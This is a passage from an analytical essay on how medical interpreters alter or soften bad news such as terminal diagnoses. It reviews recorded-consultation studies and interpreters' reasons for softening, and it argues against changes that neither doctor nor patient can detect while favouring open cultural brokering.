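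This study gives weaker evidence that professionals make fewer *serious* errors. In their abstract, Nápoles and colleagues report lower odds of a serious error with a professional in the room than with an ad hoc interpreter, and give an odds ratio of −0.06. An odds ratio can't be negative, so the figure is presumably the logarithm of one. Converted back, it is about 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.35 to 2.5, so the odds with a professional could have been much lower or more than twice as high. The interval is wide, as expected with only five visits of each kind. Converted the same way, the figures for errors of all kinds clearly favour professionals, whose odds of an error were about a third of those for ad hoc interpreters.

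Other research supports professional interpreters more firmly. In *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies. Five of these found that professional interpreters made fewer potentially consequential errors than ad hoc interpreters or no interpreter. The reviewers found no agreement on whether interpreters do best in person, by video or by telephone.

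Nápoles and colleagues also asked the patients to rate the interpreting. Patients gave professionals in the room 3.4 out of 5, the same as the relatives and the nurse, who made twice as many errors. Clinicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either. The samples are small, but this is what one would expect if neither patients nor clinicians can check an interpretation.

In *Medical Team Practices and Interpreter Alterations on Family-Centered Rounds*, Parente, Robles and colleagues (2024) recorded ten encounters on children's wards at one hospital, in which the medical team discussed a child's care with a Spanish-speaking family through an in-person interpreter. They divided the recordings into 529 segments and found alterations in 72% of them, according to Dunbar, who summarised the study for clinicians with some help from AI. Omissions were the most common, at 46%.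 Alterations had a negative effect, such as the loss of medical information, in 29% of segments and a positive one in 9%. In at least a third of all segments, therefore, the interpreter changed something without making a notable difference.

The most useful result is that interpreters omitted something more often when doctors said more before pausing. They did so 35% of the time after one sentence, 52% after two and 81% after three or more, probably because a long speech overloads the interpreter's memory. Kwan and colleagues suggest the same explanation for two studies they cite, in which interpreters made fewer errors when they worked simultaneously.

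### Conversations about serious illness

Pham's team selected and recorded ten family conferences in which doctors were likely to discuss dying. The conferences took place in intensive care units at two hospitals in Washington state. Nine physicians led them, 70 relatives attended, and certified medical interpreters worked at all ten. Kleinpell's *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* reports that interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages, or 55%. They altered 54% of what clinicians said (261 of 480 passages) and 58% of what families said (61 of 103). Most alterations that changed the information concerned the patient's disease or prognosis.

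The researchers judged 77% of the alterations potentially significant because they could affect a goal of the meeting, such as sharing accurate medical information, finding out what the patient valued, settling the aims of treatment or building rapport. Of these significant alterations, 93% were likely to hinder those goals and 7% to help. About 40% of all the passages therefore contained a potentially harmful change, and about 3% a potentially helpful one. An average conference contained 16 alterations that could have affected decisions about treatment.

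In one example that Pallimed reproduces, a doctor said "I don't know" and then explained that the patient had "a very rapidly progressing cancer". The interpreter told the family that the doctor didn't know "because it starts gradually". In another, a doctor asked a woman whether she and her husband had ever talked about what he would want in such a situation. The interpreter asked whether they had talked about what was awaiting him, so she was not asked about his wishes.

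The abstract alarmed Pallimed's writer, but the examples, some drastic and others subtle, were somewhat reassuring. The writer advises against putting much weight on the exact numbers because the sample was small and the judgements were subjective. That seems right for the 93%, which depends on raters imagining how a family might have reacted. The 55% depends less on imagination, though someone still had to decide when a difference in wording was big enough to count.

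Families who need an interpreter also hear less from clinicians. Thornton, Pham and colleagues (2008), in *Families with limited English proficiency receive less information and support*, compared ten interpreted conferences with 51 conducted in English. Clinicians spoke for an average of 10.9 minutes in the interpreted conferences and 19.6 minutes in the others. The interpreted conferences weren't longer overall, so the time spent interpreting mostly reduced the time clinicians spoke. Clinicians also made fewer supportive remarks, such as statements that valued the family's input or eased their emotional burden. Alteration rates don't capture these differences because they only measure changes to what was said.

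Thornton and colleagues almost certainly studied the same ten interpreted conferences as Pham and colleagues. Both papers report nine physicians and 70 relatives, and several researchers worked on both. The papers describe different problems in those meetings, but they do not count as independent evidence.

*Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings* (2017) covers nine meetings in a children's intensive care unit at one university hospital, all with hospital-employed interpreters. The researchers, a separate group from Pham's team, found alterations in 56% of interpreted utterances, nearly the same rate as Pham's team, and more of them in longer utterances. They advised doctors to say fewer than 20 words at a time and to ask interpreters to interrupt. Their types of alteration include patient advocacy, so speaking up for a family would add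 to the total just as forgetting half a sentence would.

The Australian cancer study is closest in subject to the kidney case. In *Interpretation in consultations with immigrant patients with cancer* (2011), Butow, Goldstein and colleagues recruited patients newly diagnosed with incurable cancer who spoke Arabic, Cantonese, Mandarin or Greek, and recorded each patient's first two consultations with an oncologist. Interpreters took part in 49 consultations, with 32 patients. A relative alone interpreted in 43% of these consultations, a professional interpreter alone in 35%, both in 18% and a health professional in 4%.

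Butow and colleagues found that 65% of professional interpreters' renderings were equivalent to the original, against 50% of relatives' renderings. Of the non-equivalent renderings, 70% were inconsequential or positive. About 10% could have led to a misunderstanding. These results are much milder than those from intensive care, even though relatives did a lot of the interpreting.

The abstract contradicts itself on relatives and professionals. It reports the difference between 65% and 50% as statistically significant (P = .02), then concludes that equivalence did not differ significantly by type of interpreter. The first result may compare raw totals while the second accounts for each interpreter contributing many renderings, but the abstract does not explain. Until this is settled, the study is poor evidence on whether professionals are more accurate than relatives with cancer patients.

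In a 2013 analysis by Butow's team, half of the doctors' speech units about prognosis did not reach the patient intact. According to a 2023 case discussion from the University of Pittsburgh, interpreters did not interpret 23% of the units and interpreted 27% non-equivalently. Of what patients said about prognosis, 59% was either not interpreted or interpreted non-equivalently.

These are the most relevant figures on bad news, but they combine professionals with relatives, so they don't show what trained interpreters do with a prognosis. They also don't clearly show that interpreters handle a prognosis less accurately than other topics. Across all topics, professionals changed 35% of renderings and relatives 50%, so the combined rate of 50% for prognosis is probably only somewhat higher than usual.

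The same analysis shows that the doctors contributed too. Oncologists were less likely to convey hope to immigrants than to Australian-born patients, and more likely to use medical jargon. They commonly acknowledged that the disease was incurable, but usually gave no timeframe. In *Grappling with cultural differences* (2011), from the same project, doctors said 1,443 words to immigrants with interpreters, compared with 2,246 to Anglo-Australian patients.

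### Why the percentages do not line up

Headline figures from these studies range from 7% to 93%, but they are percentages of different things. To make the studies comparable where possible, the last column of the table below gives the share of everything the interpreters relayed that contained a change the raters considered harmful.

| Study | Recordings | Share changed | Share of changes that mattered | Harmful share of everything relayed |
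|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues (2012) | 57 emergency visits | Counted per visit | 18% of errors | Cannot be calculated |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 primary care visits | 30% of text units | 7.1% of errors | About 2% |
| Parente and colleagues | 10 children's ward rounds | 72% of segments | About 40% of altered segments harmful | 29% |
| Pham and colleagues | 10 intensive care conferences | 55% of passages | 77% of alterations, nearly all harmful | About 40% |
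| Butow and colleagues | 49 cancer consultations | 35% (professionals), 50% (relatives) | At most 30% of changed renderings | At most 10–15% |

Much of the range from 2% to 40% comes from what the raters were looking for, since it is too wide to put down to the interpreters' skill. The Californian internists asked whether an error could affect clinical decisions or outcomes, and the 2% leaves out errors they thought only mildly significant. Pham's team asked whether a change could interfere with the goals of a conversation about dying, including rapport. Dropping a doctor's "I can see how much you love him" would probably have had no effect on treatment in the first study but might have done significant harm in the second. Neither standard is wrong, but Pham's is more appropriate for bad news because the codes treat tone as part of the message.

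The settings also differ. A check-up contains many routine exchanges that are easy to interpret, such as whether a patient still takes a tablet. A family conference has long explanations, unfamiliar terms and people in distress.

These rates are also uncertain because they come from few meetings. If Pham's 583 passages were independent observations, the 55% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But they came from only ten meetings, and an interpreter with a habit of summarising would affect dozens of passages in similar ways. Statisticians allow for this similarity by estimating how strongly passages from the same meeting are correlated, but no such estimate accompanies the 55%. If the correlation were a modest 0.1, the margin would grow to about ten points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The matching 56% from the children's unit is reassuring,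 but it comes from nine meetings and would also have a wide margin.

All of these rates also come from people who agreed to take part, and an interpreter who can see a recorder may be more careful than usual. If so, the true rates are higher, and deliberate changes are probably the ones interpreters are most likely to avoid when recorded.

### How much of it is softening

None of these studies yields a percentage for softening. Pham's team had categories for it, in which an interpreter made a prognosis less certain, turned an explicit prognosis into an implicit one, or made a harsh statement gentler. They also had categories for the opposite changes, in which the interpreter made a prognosis more certain or spelled out what the doctor had only implied. Kleinpell and Pallimed, in their accounts of the study, don't say how many alterations went in each direction.

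Butow and colleagues give figures for hardening. In 5% of non-equivalent renderings, the interpreter's tone was more authoritarian than the speaker intended, and in 3% the interpreter conveyed more certainty. An oncologist's suggestion that "we could think about stopping chemotherapy" might reach the patient as "you have to stop chemotherapy", and the patient may not realise that there is a choice. This distortion is as serious as the one in the kidney case, though interpreters seldom harden a message out of kindness.

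Omissions can also make a message harsher. Parente's team found that when doctors combined an empathetic sentence with medical information, interpreters were more likely to drop the empathetic one. This makes sense if the interpreter can't remember everything and gives priority to the facts. The doctor then sounds colder to the family. Dunbar therefore planned to say empathetic sentences separately, so that they would be interpreted.

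The direction of the changes is another reason to doubt that softening explains most of them. Interpreters who wanted to spare patients would mainly change what doctors said. But Pham's interpreters altered families' words about as often as clinicians' words (58% and 54%), and in the Australian analysis patients' remarks about prognosis were changed more often than doctors' (59% and 50%). Some of these changes may still have been protective. An interpreter might leave out a patient's "How long have I got?" to prevent a blunt answer. But protection probably doesn't account for most of the changes, because omissions on the children's wards closely followed the number of sentences.

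An interpreter may make bad news sound better by accident. The interpreter who replaced a "rapidly progressing" cancer with one that "starts gradually" made the illness sound less severe, which is softening in effect. But the resulting statement, that the doctor didn't know because the cancer starts gradually, barely makes sense. Someone trying to comfort the family would probably have said something more coherent, so this looks more like a mishearing or a lapse of memory. The family was misled either way, and a transcript cannot establish what the interpreter intended.

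In the Australian figures, interpreters left out or changed half of doctors' statements about prognosis, so softening affected at most half of them, in consultations where relatives often interpreted. The 23% that interpreters left out could include a good deal of softening, since a patient who never hears that the cancer is incurable has heard a milder message, whether the interpreter forgot the sentence or could not bear to say it. But some prognostic statements are hopeful, and leaving those out makes the news worse. The true share softened is somewhere between a little above zero and 50%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

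Error counts can also leave out softening. A transcript does not capture a gentler voice, and coders who record only the worst error in each unit will miss a softened phrase if the interpreter also left out a sentence. Interpreters can explain their reasons in interviews, as the one in the kidney case did, but nobody recorded that consultation. A study to measure softening would need both a recording and an interview. Coders would rate whether each rendering of bad news was milder than the original, harsher or the same in severity, certainty and finality. The researchers would then play the recording back to the interpreter and ask what happened.

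## Why interpreters soften bad news, and whether the reasons justify it

The table gives four possible interpreted versions, translated back into English, of the Queensland doctor's two sentences about the kidney tumor. All four are hypothetical, because nobody recorded what the patient heard.

| Rendering | What changes | What the patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a huge tumor on your kidney. There is nothing I can do about it." | Nothing, if it sounds as blunt as it does in English | Any cushion, and perhaps the ability to listen to what comes next |
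| "I'm afraid there is a very large tumor on your kidney, and there is nothing I can do about it." | The tone | A sign of how this doctor talks to patients |
| "There is a very large tumor on your kidney." | The second sentence disappears | The news that this doctor has no treatment to offer |
| "There is a very large tumor on your kidney. We will do everything we can." | The second sentence becomes a promise | The same news, and any reason to suspect that something is missing |

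The version a patient hears affects what they ask next. Someone who has heard either of the first two may ask how long they have, or whether another doctor could help. Whether another doctor could help may be a very good question, since "nothing I can do" may have meant only that surgery was impossible. Someone who has heard only about the tumor will probably ask when the operation is, and the doctor, who has just explained that he can do nothing, may take this for denial. Someone who has heard the promise may not ask anything.

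The third version is tempting because every word of it is true. The interpreter could honestly tell a colleague that they had added nothing, but the patient would still go home expecting treatment.

In interviews and surveys, interpreters give several reasons for changing what they hear. These are their own accounts of their motives, often given long after the event, but some of the reasons are good.

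### Sparing the patient a shock

Bhalla and colleagues quote a case in which a family doctor, short of time, came in, picked up a printout of a woman's HIV test result and said, "Yup, you're positive." The interpreter feared that the woman "would enter into a state of shock" and miss the information about treatment. She had moved to Canada less than a year earlier and spoke almost no English. Her husband had told her he had leukemia. He died three weeks before the appointment, and another clinician then told her that he had died of AIDS.

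The interpreter told the patient that the tests were positive. She believed this kept the meaning, since the tests could only be the patient's, and gave the woman a little distance from the news. When she described the case at a training session, the trainer reprimanded her for being unfaithful to the doctor's words.

Her argument has four premises:

- The patient needs to understand her treatment options.
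- The doctor's exact words would shock her too much for that.
- Gentler words would shock her less.
- Gentler words would still tell her that she has HIV.

If all four are true, the gentler version leaves the patient better informed than the exact one. This argument is stronger than an appeal to kindness alone because it has the same goal as the duty of accuracy, which is to help the patient understand.

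The trainer objected that interpreters should ask what would happen if the patient spoke English. She would have heard the doctor's words unsoftened, so the interpreter should not soften them either. An English-speaking patient would probably also have known more about the health system, and could have asked the doctor to slow down or explain. But that difference is mainly a reason to give the patient more time and explanation, and changing "you" to "the tests" does not provide either.

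A better objection is that the interpreter, who had worked with the patient before, had only a few seconds to predict how much each wording would shock her. The woman had just lost her husband and had reason to fear that he had infected her, so the diagnosis itself was probably far more shocking than the pronoun. If the gentler wording did leave her calm, she may have understood and had a moment to collect herself, or she may not have realised that the result was hers or that "positive" was bad. Her reaction would look much the same in either case.

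The interpreter's choice can still be defended, because the doctor was about to discuss treatment, which would have exposed a misunderstanding fairly quickly. But this defense works only because she kept the diagnosis. A patient who doesn't know she has HIV can't make sense of a conversation about HIV drugs. A patient who hasn't heard that the kidney doctor can do nothing will struggle to see why a palliative care nurse has come to talk about pain relief. Leaving out the worst fact defeats the purpose of sparing the patient the shock, unless the interpreter supplies it later.

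Some interpreters change more than pronouns. Hancox and colleagues summarise an American study in which 17 Spanish-speaking interpreters, nearly all nationally certified, described strict accuracy as "challenging" or "unrealistic" at times. They said they occasionally changed a message on purpose when the patient's emotional wellbeing was at stake, but that this was rare. They generally put accuracy ahead of their own comfort.

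### Making up for a blunt doctor

In many of the interviews, interpreters had more difficulty with the doctor's manner than with the news. The same Spanish-speaking interpreters preferred to stay neutral when the doctor was empathetic. In another American study, interpreters felt they had to "protect" the patient from the physician. A Chinese-speaking interpreter accepted that her profession requires her to repeat what the provider says, but found the provider's wording "a little bit too harsh" at times. Interpreters in Queensland felt personally responsible for conveying bad news sensitively, and found this hard when the doctor's language wasn't sensitive enough.

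An interpreter could defend leaving out a doctor's harshness by arguing that it hurts the patient and tells them nothing about their illness. On this view, a more skilful doctor would have given the same facts without it, so the interpreter removes only something that nobody should have said.

An interpreter can't always tell whether a doctor is being blunt for a reason. In the Stanford case, where the patient turned to the interpreter and said, "So I'm dying," the doctor had also told the patient that they had already talked about this, and wanted her to accept it so that she would not have to keep coming back to the hospital. According to the interviews in *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients*, the interpreter felt that the patient finally accepted it at that moment. This is one person's memory of one conversation, and a gentler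 doctor might have helped her accept it sooner. But if the patient had already heard a milder version and not taken it in, an interpreter who softened the message would have repeated that failure without knowing it.

Interpreters often lack this background. Another interpreter in that study said that the hospital's protocol called for briefing interpreters before they entered the room, but that this usually didn't happen. She called the briefing essential for serious illness, because she needed to know what the patient already knew and what tone to follow.

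Softening also hides the doctor's mistake from the doctor. If "Yup, you're positive" produces a stunned silence, the doctor may notice that something went wrong. If the interpreter softens the sentence, the doctor sees a composed patient, concludes that the approach works, and uses it with the next patient, who may have a different interpreter or none. A third Stanford interpreter said she had heard another doctor handle the same kind of conversation better, "but I can't substitute what he said for what you're saying."

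The best reply is that some remarks serve no purpose, and the doctor would take them back if given the chance. In one of Bhalla and colleagues' cases, a medical resident met an elderly man with severe scoliosis (curvature of the spine) and exclaimed, "Wow! This is the worst case I have ever seen." The interpreter, working into Chinese, told the resident that he appeared very excited and asked how he would like her to interpret the remark. After a pause, he asked her to tell the patient that he was very happy to meet him, and she did.

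Bhalla and colleagues describe this as sacrificing accuracy to protect the patient and the relationship. That seems too harsh on the interpreter, because the resident decided what the patient would hear. But the patient missed a fact about how severe his condition was, which an English-speaking patient would have heard in the rude exclamation. The interpreter could be confident that the resident would discuss the spine later, but nobody could have been confident of that if the remark had been "There's nothing I can do about it."

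### When the language has no word for it

Much of the language doctors use to discuss the end of life doesn't translate. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of "goals of care", which means what a patient most wants treatment to achieve, such as more time or less pain. Some languages have no comparable term. Almost all the doctors in *No Easy Talk* reported barriers to these conversations. They had particular difficulty with technical terms such as "cardio-pulmonary resuscitation" and "ventilators", and with vague phrases such as "heroic measures". An approximate translation can mislead a patient about what the doctor is offering.

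This gives interpreters the most respectable reason for changing a message, because there is no exact version to be faithful to:

- Interpreters must convey the full meaning.
- The patient's language has no term with that meaning.
- Any rendering will therefore add something or leave something out.
- Since the interpreter has to choose, they may choose the gentlest wording.

The first three premises are sound, but having to choose does not make every choice acceptable. A missing word is a reason to explain what the doctor means, not to say something milder, and a good explanation can easily be harsher than the original term. A Chinese-speaking interpreter quoted by Hancox and colleagues said that "hospice" roughly translates as comforting care before you die. She also had to add context so that the patient would not misunderstand what the doctor was describing. The English word does not mention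 death but her translation did, so the lack of an equivalent made the message more explicit.

Leaving out the explanation can cause problems too. The review *The effect of language discordance on the experience of palliative care* reports that some health care providers objected to interpreters who did not translate verbatim, while others found that interpreters who did not fully convey the context of an issue left people with an incomplete understanding of care. An interpreter who translates "goals of care" word for word might satisfy the first group but cause the problem the second group described.

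Sometimes a phrase has several accurate translations, and one is kinder. The Chinese-speaking interpreter who found some doctors too harsh said that Chinese has many words that are more polite than simply telling someone they are going to die. English has them too, and a woman who hears that her husband has passed away knows that he is dead. If the Chinese phrases are understood as clearly, they are faithful renderings of "you are going to die", and choosing one is ordinary good interpreting.

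Some polite phrases are less clear. "Your husband is no longer suffering" might mean that he has died or that the painkillers have worked. Interpreters have to judge whether this patient, in this conversation, will take a phrase to mean death, since a patient from another region or generation may not know the convention. When the interpreter is unsure what the doctor means, NCIHC suggests asking, as in its "comfort measures only" example. If the doubt is about what the patient will understand, the plainer phrase is safer.

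The language argument does little to justify the softening in the kidney case. "Tumor" might need care in some languages, but "There's nothing I can do about it" uses everyday words, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain why an interpreter would replace it with a promise.

### What the interpreter cannot bear to say

"I could not do that," the Queensland interpreter said. This reason is different because it concerns the interpreter's feelings, not the patient's. It deserves to be taken seriously, since the work can be very upsetting.

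Hancox and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of palliative care conversations, of which eight used interviews, two were surveys and one evaluated a training course. Interpreters described stress, sadness, guilt at conveying bad news, and loneliness when they felt cut off from the clinical team. Some cried, and some refused to work with palliative care patients. Prentice and colleagues interviewed five British interpreters, one of whom said she would take the conversation home with her and worry about the patient. A patient's death could feel to an interpreter like losing a loved one.

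In *Working experiences of remote interpreters in health care settings*, a study in Austria and Germany, 22% of respondents mentioned emotional stress, and one said that interpreting by video from home made it hard to separate herself from the client. According to *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec*, doctors and nurses who felt isolated and tired relied on interpreters for their own emotional support, which added to the interpreters' stress.

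It is unclear how common serious distress is among interpreters. Hancox and colleagues included only studies that documented emotional effects, so they would have missed places where the work causes few. The two surveys' results also seem to conflict. In the American survey, 76% of interpreters found end-of-life conversations more stressful than others. In the Australian one, nobody scored high for burnout or for secondary traumatic stress, which is distress from exposure to other people's trauma, and about 84% scored low on each.

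These results conflict less than they seem to. The American survey compared types of conversation, while the Australian one measured the lasting effects of the job. A conversation can be much harder than usual without wearing the interpreter out, especially if it happens less than once a month, as it did for half the Australians. Only 15% of the Americans said they were uncomfortable interpreting end-of-life discussions, though most found them stressful. The Australian scores were higher among younger and less experienced interpreters, who may be the most likely to freeze when a doctor gives terrible news.

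Following the rules can cause distress too. Bhalla and colleagues found emotional or moral distress in 37 of the 112 publications they reviewed. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do when institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. One recurring source was strict adherence to the conduit role, which often kept interpreters from comforting patients or speaking up for them. So an employer who insists on exact repetition is asking interpreters to bear this distress, and the interpreters have a fair claim to support in return.

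But interpreters' distress doesn't entitle them to change the message. Even if nobody should have to do something that causes them serious distress, an interpreter can stop, ask for a moment, or ask a colleague to take over. Softening shifts the burden to the patient, who did not agree to it and doesn't know about it. The patient is also less able to bear it, because the interpreter will move on to another appointment while the patient still has to plan for the illness.

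An interpreter's distress is better seen as an excuse for softening bad news than as a justification for it. Few people would much blame a good interpreter who hears "There's nothing I can do about it", looks at the patient's face and can't bring themselves to repeat it. But an excuse only reduces the blame for a mistake, which still needs correcting. If distress justified the softening, there would be no mistake, and the interpreter could leave the patient believing the milder version.

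A serious objection to stopping is that it may leave the patient with no interpreter. At two in the morning, or in a language that only one person in the city interprets, a softened message might be better than none if the softening is slight. This is less plausible for the promise to do everything possible, because a patient who hears it will think they have understood the doctor, while a patient with no interpreter at least knows they haven't.

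Interpreters also can't always tell whether they are softening the news to spare the patient or themselves, because the patient's fear and their own distress both push them towards a milder word. One test is to imagine telling the doctor immediately afterwards exactly what they said. An interpreter who used a polite phrase for dying probably wouldn't mind, but one who would dread that conversation has probably gone beyond helping the patient understand.

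### The case against a change that nobody knows about

When an interpreter changes a message without saying so, the patient makes decisions without the facts and the doctor proceeds as if the patient had them, whatever the interpreter's motive. Neither can find out that the message was changed.

Missing facts matter most when a patient is asked to consent. *‘Sign and move on’: Interpreter awareness of legal and ethical informed consent in maternity care*, an article from a project about parents with limited English, is about the gap between consent as a legal requirement and its wider ethical purpose. The parents may agree to something without fully understanding the medical language. A patient whose interpreter has softened the news can easily end up in the same position. The doctor has explained everything and the signature looks valid, but the patient has agreed to something other than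 what the doctor proposed.

Softening can also make a refusal uninformed. Suppose the kidney patient has heard, "We will do everything we can." The doctor then offers a referral to palliative care. To the patient this sounds like giving up early, so they decline and ask again about surgery. The doctor records that the patient refused palliative care, and anyone who later reads the notes will think the choice was informed.

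The doctor's false belief also affects later visits. At the next one, the doctor may say, "As we discussed, we can't remove it." If a different interpreter conveys this accurately, the patient learns in passing that the illness is beyond surgery. If a daughter is interpreting, as relatives often do at follow-up appointments, she has to break the news herself. The first interpreter has only delayed the shock and left someone less prepared to deal with it.

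Because nobody can detect the change, nobody can check the interpreter's judgement either. Doctors soften bad news too. The oncologists recorded by Butow's team commonly told patients that the disease was incurable but left out how long they had to live. This does not justify giving interpreters the same freedom, because a doctor who softens the news knows what they left out. They can watch how the patient responds, return to the subject next week and answer for the decision if it goes badly.

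The interpreter also doesn't know how much the doctor has already softened the news. Suppose a doctor thinks another round of chemotherapy has a 5% chance of helping, but softens this to "it probably won't help". If the interpreter then says "it might not help", the patient may reasonably imagine a chance of about half. Two small, kind adjustments may lead the patient to spend their last good month having chemotherapy.

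If interpreters were generally allowed to conceal the worst, patients who knew this would also have little reason to believe one who said that the tumor had gone. Lobb, Butow and colleagues (2012) note in *A bridge between cultures* that earlier research with cancer patients from linguistic minorities had found accuracy to be a key concern, along with interpreters' professionalism and continuity. This suggests that these patients would object to secret editing, though it doesn't prove that they would all want blunt news.

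If interpreters may change a doctor's words out of kindness, it is also hard to limit them to cases that outsiders would approve of. In another example from Bhalla and colleagues, a doctor told a pregnant patient that she needed amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. The interpreter told the patient that it was not a good test, that she didn't need it, and to forget it. The interpreter may well have been trying to protect her. Anyone who thinks good intentions justify secretly changing a doctor's words will struggle to explain what this interpreter did wrong.

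Some patients prefer not to know, and some families ask clinicians not to tell the patient, which raises separate questions about culture and consent. But an interpreter who silently leaves something out takes away the patient's choice about whether to know.

### If no rendering is perfect

One answer from defenders of the interpreter's discretion is that perfect equivalence does not exist. No word in another language matches "huge" in every respect, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that people who speak only one language may not realise how often literal translations mislead. Defenders argue that interpreters can't have a duty to be perfectly accurate if that is impossible, and that departures from accuracy are a matter of degree.

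Changes in meaning are a matter of degree, but some are clearly too large. Two excellent interpreters might disagree over whether to render "huge" as "very large" or "enormous", but neither would defend translating "There's nothing I can do about it" as "We will do everything we can." The duty of accuracy allows a range of renderings, but that range has limits.

A related answer is that the conduit role is a fiction. *When Distress Goes Unseen*, a paper on mental health in consultations across languages, summarises research showing that interpreters help to coordinate who speaks, manage information, clarify meaning and negotiate authority. Angelelli, who recorded 392 interpreted encounters at a Californian hospital, found that interpreters controlled the flow of conversation and sometimes replaced one of the speakers. Professional guidance goes beyond the conduit role too. *Feasibility, Acceptability,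 and Preliminary Performance of Check In*, a study of a guide for briefing interpreters, reports that IMIA's best practice guidelines also describe the interpreter as a cultural mediator.

All of this is good evidence that interpreters are participants, but participants are responsible when they mislead people. An interpreter takes an active part in the conversation both by interrupting a doctor to ask for shorter sentences and by changing a prognosis, but the doctor and patient can see only the first. The objection to unannounced softening depends on that difference, so it holds even if we stop describing interpreters as conduits.

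The conduit critics are right, however, that when several renderings of a sentence are equally faithful, the interpreter is choosing among them. This makes the interpreter's position harder, because they can't defend the choice by saying, "I only repeated it." An interpreter who picks the most brutal word available when a kinder one would have been just as exact has made a poor choice.

The last justification is that some alterations help. Researchers who recorded family conferences and ward rounds judged a small minority of changes to be beneficial, so a rule against every alteration would forbid some good ones. The most obvious candidates are explanations, such as a sentence about what hospice is. But the interpreter can tell the doctor, "I explained what hospice means," and the explanation helps the patient just as much.

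Softening a fact usually stops working once the interpreter discloses it. If the interpreter tells the doctor, "I said that you would do everything you could," the doctor will probably correct it. If the interpreter tells the patient, "The doctor put it more strongly than that," the patient will ask what the doctor said. A change that works only while neither person knows about it doesn't help them communicate.

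### Gentle wording and softened facts

How a message sounds is different from what it leads the patient to believe. If a gentler phrase would still leave the patient thinking that the illness is as serious, the doctor as sure, and the outcome as final as the doctor conveyed, it may be kinder, but it does not soften the news in the sense that matters most for the patient's decisions.

The reasons interpreters give support different changes:

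| Reason | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The words would shock the patient | A pause, or a less abrupt way to say the same thing | Leaving out a fact that the patient needs to make sense of the rest |
| The doctor was needlessly blunt | Asking the doctor to rephrase, and at most a gentler tone | A smaller tumor or a better prognosis |
| The language has no equivalent | An explanation, or a polite phrase that the patient will understand | A phrase whose main attraction is that it is vague |
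| The interpreter cannot bear to say it | Stopping, asking for help, or correcting the rendering afterwards | Any lasting change to the message |

"I'm afraid there is a very large tumor on your kidney, and there is nothing I can do about it" passes all three questions. If the doctor was brutal, it still changes the tone, and the patient may think the doctor regrets what he said. When there is no time to ask the doctor to rephrase, this change seems small and forgivable.

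"Growth" is more doubtful because a patient who has never discussed cancer might take it to mean something minor that a dermatologist could remove. If the interpreter can't tell what the patient knows, "tumor" is the better word.

Well-meant changes to how certain a statement sounds are the hardest to notice, even for the interpreter making them. Interpreters should therefore be more careful with small words such as "probably", "some" and "yet" than with adjectives like "huge". A patient who hears "very large" instead of "huge" will probably make the same plans, but if the interpreter adds "yet" to "there is nothing we can do", the patient may wait for a treatment that does not exist.

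An interpreter can acceptably leave out the second sentence for a minute if they mean to say it once the patient has taken in the first, and if they tell the doctor that they have not finished. Otherwise, the omission becomes the third version in the kidney case. An interpreter who has gone further and promised that the doctor will do everything possible can still correct this before the patient leaves. That will be harder than the moment they were trying to avoid, because the patient now has to lose a hope that the interpreter gave them.

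## Cultural brokering and other open ways to intervene

The interpreter in the kidney case had choices besides repeating "There's nothing I can do about it" or changing it. They could have stopped, spoken in their own name, and made sure that both the doctor and the patient knew what the interpreter had said. Interpreters do this routinely over small things, such as asking a doctor to spell the name of a drug. It is harder when a doctor's way of giving bad news will seem cruel or make no sense to the patient. Cultural brokering is one way to deal with that.

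### Brokering, softening and advocacy

*Conditions for communication between health care professionals and parents*, a study of a hospital ward for newborn babies, gives a simple example of cultural brokering. A nurse said that a guide on the ward helped staff with cultural differences, such as the belief that colostrum, the first milk, is dirty. A nurse who knows this can talk to a reluctant mother about that worry without anyone altering what either of them says.

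Interpreters can use the same knowledge to soften a message. For *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany* (2025), Luetke Lanfer, Touzel and Reifegerste interviewed 10 language mediators and 15 doctors who also interpret for colleagues. Most had some training in interpreting, from a single three-hour course to a six-month programme. Interviewees said that people in Middle Eastern countries convey bad news gently, with hope and reassurance, while German doctors are more direct. Some mediators felt they had to soften the doctors' statements. The researchers classed "packaging" bad news as cultural brokering.

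That gives two different acts the same name. An interpreter might tell a German doctor that the patient will probably expect some reassurance first, and let the doctor decide whether to offer any. Or the interpreter might add the reassurance while interpreting the German into Arabic. Both interpreters use the same knowledge of the culture, but the second softens the news and leaves the doctor unaware of what the patient expects.

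One mediator with a Turkish background falls somewhere between open intervention and silent softening. She thought doctors gave bad news too fast, and wanted to add "I'm sorry, it will be fine. Think positively." She always told the doctor what she had said, and doctors usually didn't mind. This is much better than silent softening, because the doctor can correct her. But the patient also needs to know whose words these are. "I'm sorry" is harmless from either of them, but a cancer patient who thinks the doctor said "it will be fine" has received a false prognosis.

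Under standard 2.1 of NCIHC's draft code, both sides should always know whom the interpreter is speaking for. Interpreters can open with "This is the interpreter speaking" or "The interpreter wonders", and they tell everyone present what was said in any side conversation. Another of the German mediators often had to explain to teenagers from Afghan villages what an allergy was before they could say whether they had one. Doctors wondered what was going on and whether he was manipulating the conversation, so he told them what he was explaining.

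Advocacy goes further than brokering. A broker supplies information and leaves the decision to the doctor and patient, while an advocate tries to bring about a particular result for the patient.

NCIHC sets a high threshold for this in standard 9.1. Interpreters may advocate during a consultation when all of the following are true:

- they have objective and verifiable evidence of a risk to someone;
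- the possible harm, physical or emotional, is serious, imminent and avoidable;
- they have raised the problem with the person who could correct it, and the risk remains.

Emotional harm counts, so a doctor's brutality could in principle justify advocacy. Grief at an accurate diagnosis wouldn't, because it could be avoided only by hiding the diagnosis. The interpreter must also raise the matter openly before advocating, and so can't go straight from hearing a shocking sentence to privately deciding what the patient should hear.

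Interpreters also ask themselves whether the patient wants an advocate. In NCIHC's scenario of the rude surgeon, the interpreter offered to press for more politeness. The patient said no, because they wanted an excellent surgeon and didn't care about his manners. Quietly polishing the surgeon's remarks would have addressed a problem this patient didn't have.

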